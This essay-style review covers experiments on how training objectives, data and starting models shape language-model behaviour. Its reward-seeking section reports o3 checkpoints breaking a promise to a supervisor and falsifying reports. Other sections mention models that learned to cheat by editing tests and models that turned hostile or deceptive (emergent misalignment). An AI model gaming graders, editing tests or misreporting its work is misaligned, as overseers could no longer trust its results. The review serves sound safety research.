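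Even a complete list of a language model's next-token probabilities would not show how the model computes them. Suppose two models always agree on the probability of each chess move, but one looks the moves up in a table and the other works out the consequences of each move. An engineer could change the second model's play in thousands of positions at once by changing the value it stores for a queen, whereas the first model stores no such value.

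## Experiments on how far the objective explains a trained model's behaviour

Experiments can help show how much of a particular model's behaviour its training objective explains. Researchers can change one part of the training and see whether the behaviour changes, or they can look in a trained model for habits they would expect from its objective.

### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues looked for such habits. They expected a system trained by autoregression, which means predicting each token from the ones before it, to do better when the correct answer was probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

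One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was right 51 per cent of the time when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was improbable. The decoding steps are the same whatever the message says, so GPT-4 was not simply applying the decoding rule.

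Next-token training is a plausible cause of the models' better performance on ordinary sentences, but McCoy and colleagues did not vary it. People, too, find ordinary sentences easier to make out in a smudged letter. The models also did better at decoding text shifted by 13 places than by rarer shifts. People have long used a shift of 13 to hide spoilers online, so this advantage seems to come from the training text. If people had used a shift of 12 instead, the same objective would presumably have produced a model that was better at 12. McCoy and colleagues allow for this by treating the training task, the distribution of the training text and the model's architecture as separate parts of the problem a language model must solve.

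*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model also trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. o1 did much better than earlier models on many of them, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it still did better and used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was probable.

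This suggests that the effects of next-token training can survive later training with a different objective. It does not show how much the later training weakened them, because o1 differed from the earlier models in other ways too. The model is also old now. If a newer model decoded every message correctly, its accuracy would not show the effect, although it might still need more tokens for the improbable messages.

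### Four stages of one training run

Reinforcement learning, in which an automated process called a *grader* scores a model's answers, may leave traces of its own. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please the grader will act like one that tries to do what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

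Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If each tends to write in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the grader's supposed preference influences the model more than the users' does. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model could not simply imitate that behaviour.

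Giving the model documents about only the grader did not work, because a model that learned the grader liked a style tended to infer that users liked it too. A change in its code might then have been an attempt to please either.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four *checkpoints*, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, using three features of coding style. This took 36 specially trained copies of each checkpoint. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other three grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The results of comparisons among the other three changed comparatively little.

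That contrast is evidence against the idea that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, but it isn't decisive. Better absorption would magnify whatever preference a model already had, and o3 may have had little preference between, for example, users and the law. Højmark and colleagues checked this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the change.

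They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
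|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high with the first set of documents as with the second, and by the late checkpoint they were about 68 times as high. The results were similar on a second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

No real grader had the preferences described in these documents. When a copy of o3 used single quotation marks because it had learned that the grader liked them, it was following a belief about reward rather than the reward itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what the late checkpoint's weights do, but weaker evidence that the reward made them that way, because nobody trained o3 for equally long on the same tasks with a different reward.

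In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by doing something the designers did not intend. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game is hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A language model that does not tamper with its tests because it expects the grader to notice cheating is seeking reward without hacking, and its behaviour would look just as its developers intended.

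However, the two often go together. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one feature of coding style, the swap in the documents shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

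In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times, warn that a null result on an unfamiliar model could mean either that the training did not produce reward-seeking or that the method failed to detect it. Their definition of reward-seeking includes models that please the grader only as a means to something else, so even the o3 result does not refute Turner's argument that training on reward need not make a system want reward for its own sake.

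### Random and wrong rewards

Replacing a reward with one that contains no information is a more direct way to find out what the reward contributes. Engineers often train models on mathematics by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues tried giving the reward at random, and also tried rewarding wrong answers.

Training that rewarded correct answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's language model for mathematics, by about 29 percentage points on a test of 500 problems. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24 points, and giving rewards at random raised it by about 21. Models from the Llama and OLMo families often gained little or nothing from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

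With the simplest update, random rewards can't teach a model anything on average, because the pushes on each score cancel when the reward does not depend on the answer. Subtracting a constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged for the same reason. But these experiments used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the others. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives the GRPO formula, which includes a limit on how far a round of training can usefully move a token's probability.

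Suppose that limit is 20 per cent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches its limits at 0.08 and 0.12. If chance raises it above 0.12, further upward pushes have no effect, but downward pushes still do. Below 0.08, only upward pushes have an effect. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. The rule can therefore pull this token back up after a fall but never back down after a rise. In this way, random rewards can make a model's most common choices even more common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes such training as mainly changing *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities.

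Whether this helps depends on the model's most common choices. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote Python code while working through a problem, even though it could not run the code. Shao and colleagues found code in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in more than 90 per cent afterwards, and writing code was associated with better results. A model without a useful habit like this has less to gain from training that strengthens its habits.

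Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that only correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memory and traces them to particular layers. But the paper assumes part of what its tests are meant to establish, because it counts any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as one the model had already seen.

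On either explanation, much of the improvement came from something already in the starting model. *Select and Improve* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment. In that experiment, reinforcement learning worked largely by selecting among problem-solving strategies that had appeared in the model's pretraining data, and it could select different strategies for different problems. Improving the strategies themselves was sometimes less important than selecting among them.

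Geodesic, a research group that studies models before reinforcement learning, calls one effect of the starting model "rich-get-richer dynamics". The simplest reward-based update shows how this can happen. If only one answer earns a reward of 1 and the model gives it with probability p, the average push on that answer's score is proportional to p(1 − p). This value is 0.16 for a model that gives the answer with probability 0.2 and about 0.02 for one that gives it with probability 0.02, so the same reward has about eight times the effect on the first model.

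Correct rewards still did best with Qwen2.5-Math, and they were the only ones that worked reliably on new problems. But they explain only part of the rise in the model's score on the original test. Someone who had seen only the run with correct rewards could easily have credited them with all 29 points.

### The same responses under different instructions

Researchers can also keep the responses and the loss the same and change the accompanying instructions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used this to control which traits a model learns. In one demonstration, every response in the training data was in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained on them in the ordinary way learns both habits. If every training example also includes the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is absent.

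The training data never contained a Spanish response without capitals or an English response with them, so the two traits always occurred together, like redness and roundness in Sober's marbles. Unlike in Sober's example, the experimenters could decide which of the two traits the model would acquire.

In a more worrying case, models trained to write computer code with security flaws sometimes become hostile or deceptive in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training largely prevented this when the model was later used without the instruction.

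This may be because next-token training pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a model gives the next token of some flawed code a probability of 0.1 under ordinary instructions, but 0.9 when told to be evil. Telling the model to be evil then reduces the push from 0.9 to 0.1. The instruction has already made the flawed code likely, so the weights need to change much less.

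The model still learns something from the flawed code. When the experimenters told the inoculated models "You are evil", the bad behaviour readily came back. It also returned to some degree with "You write insecure code" and even with "You write secure code". Training had therefore tied the behaviour to a range of situations somewhat like those in training, not just to the meaning of one instruction. Højmark and colleagues discuss the technique as a partial remedy for the effects of reward hacking, but note that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in other settings.

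In these experiments the starting model, the responses and the loss formula were the same, yet the trained models behaved differently. A description such as "we trained it to imitate insecure code" therefore leaves out a cause of the result. One could also fairly say that the objective changed, because training now lowered the loss on the responses *given the instruction*, but then the objective includes the data as well as the formula.

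*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the data at an earlier stage, pretraining. It found that a model's later behaviour depends partly on how AI is described in that data, and that adding more positive accounts of AI made models behave better. The additions lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points. Here too, the objective was next-token prediction throughout, so it does not explain why the models behaved differently.

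### Why traits spread during training

Some recent work tries to measure how training changes a trait that no one deliberately rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, with a model's possible answers in place of organisms. Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, and let w be the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Then

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, s).

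Suppose a model's answers to a set of questions fall into four kinds, and training multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.5 and of each incorrect one by 0.5:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a numbered list | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Correct, without a list | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Incorrect, with a numbered list | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Incorrect, without a list | 0.40 | 0.20 |

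The share of answers with lists rises from 40 to 50 per cent, although the reward depends only on correctness. This increase equals Cov(w, s), which is 0.1. If correct and incorrect answers had been equally likely to include lists, the covariance would have been zero and lists would not have become more common.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* first used GRPO to train a table of probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and the experimenters varied the association between that measure and an unrewarded trait. As expected, the trait spread when the association was positive and declined when it was negative. Further experiments used small language models and covered traits of their internal activity as well as of their answers.

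The equation shows that lists spread along with correct answers. It can't show whether lists helped the model reach correct answers, perhaps by making it work in steps, or merely appeared alongside them. To find out, an engineer would have to add or remove lists without changing the rest of the model's method.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues go further in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), introducing Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want to replace qualitative arguments about why undesirable traits spread with quantities that researchers can compare and test, and they have checked the framework on several reinforcement learning systems.

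One of its predictions is that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is such a strategy, because every environment has a grader. Suppose reward-seeking starts with a thousandth of the weight of a narrow habit that works in one environment, and each of 100 updates increases the weight of any strategy that earned a reward by 10 per cent. If all the updates happen in that environment, both grow by the same factor and reward-seeking still has a thousandth of the habit's weight. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own narrow habit, each habit is reinforced only ten times and grows 2.6-fold, while reward-seeking is reinforced all 100 times, grows almost 14,000-fold and ends up with about five times the weight of each habit.

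*Physics of RL* makes a similar prediction from another simplified model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to prevail. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. These models leave out a good deal, including the possibility that a real network learns to recognise each environment and keeps a separate habit for it.

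The prediction somewhat resembles the uniform-effect requirement, although this comparison does not come from van der Weij and colleagues. A strategy that succeeds in every environment would satisfy the requirement, and varied training favours such strategies.

However, the requirement is a rule about what to call a cause, whereas van der Weij and colleagues predict how much a trait will grow. If seeking reward helped a model in 95 environments and hurt it by as much in each of the other five, it would fail the requirement, like the moss allele that was harmful only in bogs. It would still grow far more than a habit that helped in only one environment. In this respect the prediction is closer to the average-effect account of causes. Unlike an allele, a model can also learn to seek reward in the 95 environments and do something else in the five.

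### Separating the objective from the rest of training

A trained model depends on its objective, its data, the starting model and the *optimiser*, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights. To separate their effects, researchers would have to vary them independently. Even with two versions of each, that would take 16 training runs, and more to allow for chance. The o3 study followed one run. Because Shao and colleagues varied both the reward and the starting model, they could discover that the effect of one depended on the other.

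When causes interact like this, an experiment on one model cannot show what share of a result the objective is responsible for in general. Qwen2.5-Math gained only about 8 points more from correct rewards than from random ones. For a model that gained nothing from random rewards, the whole improvement would depend on the rewards being correct. Comparing model families also does not show which difference between them matters, because Qwen, Llama and OLMo differ in pretraining text, architecture and much else.

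In reinforcement learning, no experiment can change the reward and keep the data fixed unless it stops the model from learning from its own answers. If two runs start with the same model and questions but use different rewards, their data will differ after the first few steps. An engineer can count this as an effect of the objective, but the effect reaches the weights through the data.

The optimiser is the least studied of the four in these experiments, and the line between it and the objective is not always clear. GRPO's limit on changes in probability is part of the formula that the program maximises, so one engineer may count it as part of the objective. Another may count it as part of the optimiser because it is meant to keep the steps small. They can still agree on what would happen to Qwen2.5-Math if someone removed the limit. Similarly, two biologists can agree on the effect of replacing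 a sickle allele while disagreeing about whether the allele paired with it belongs to the gene's environment.
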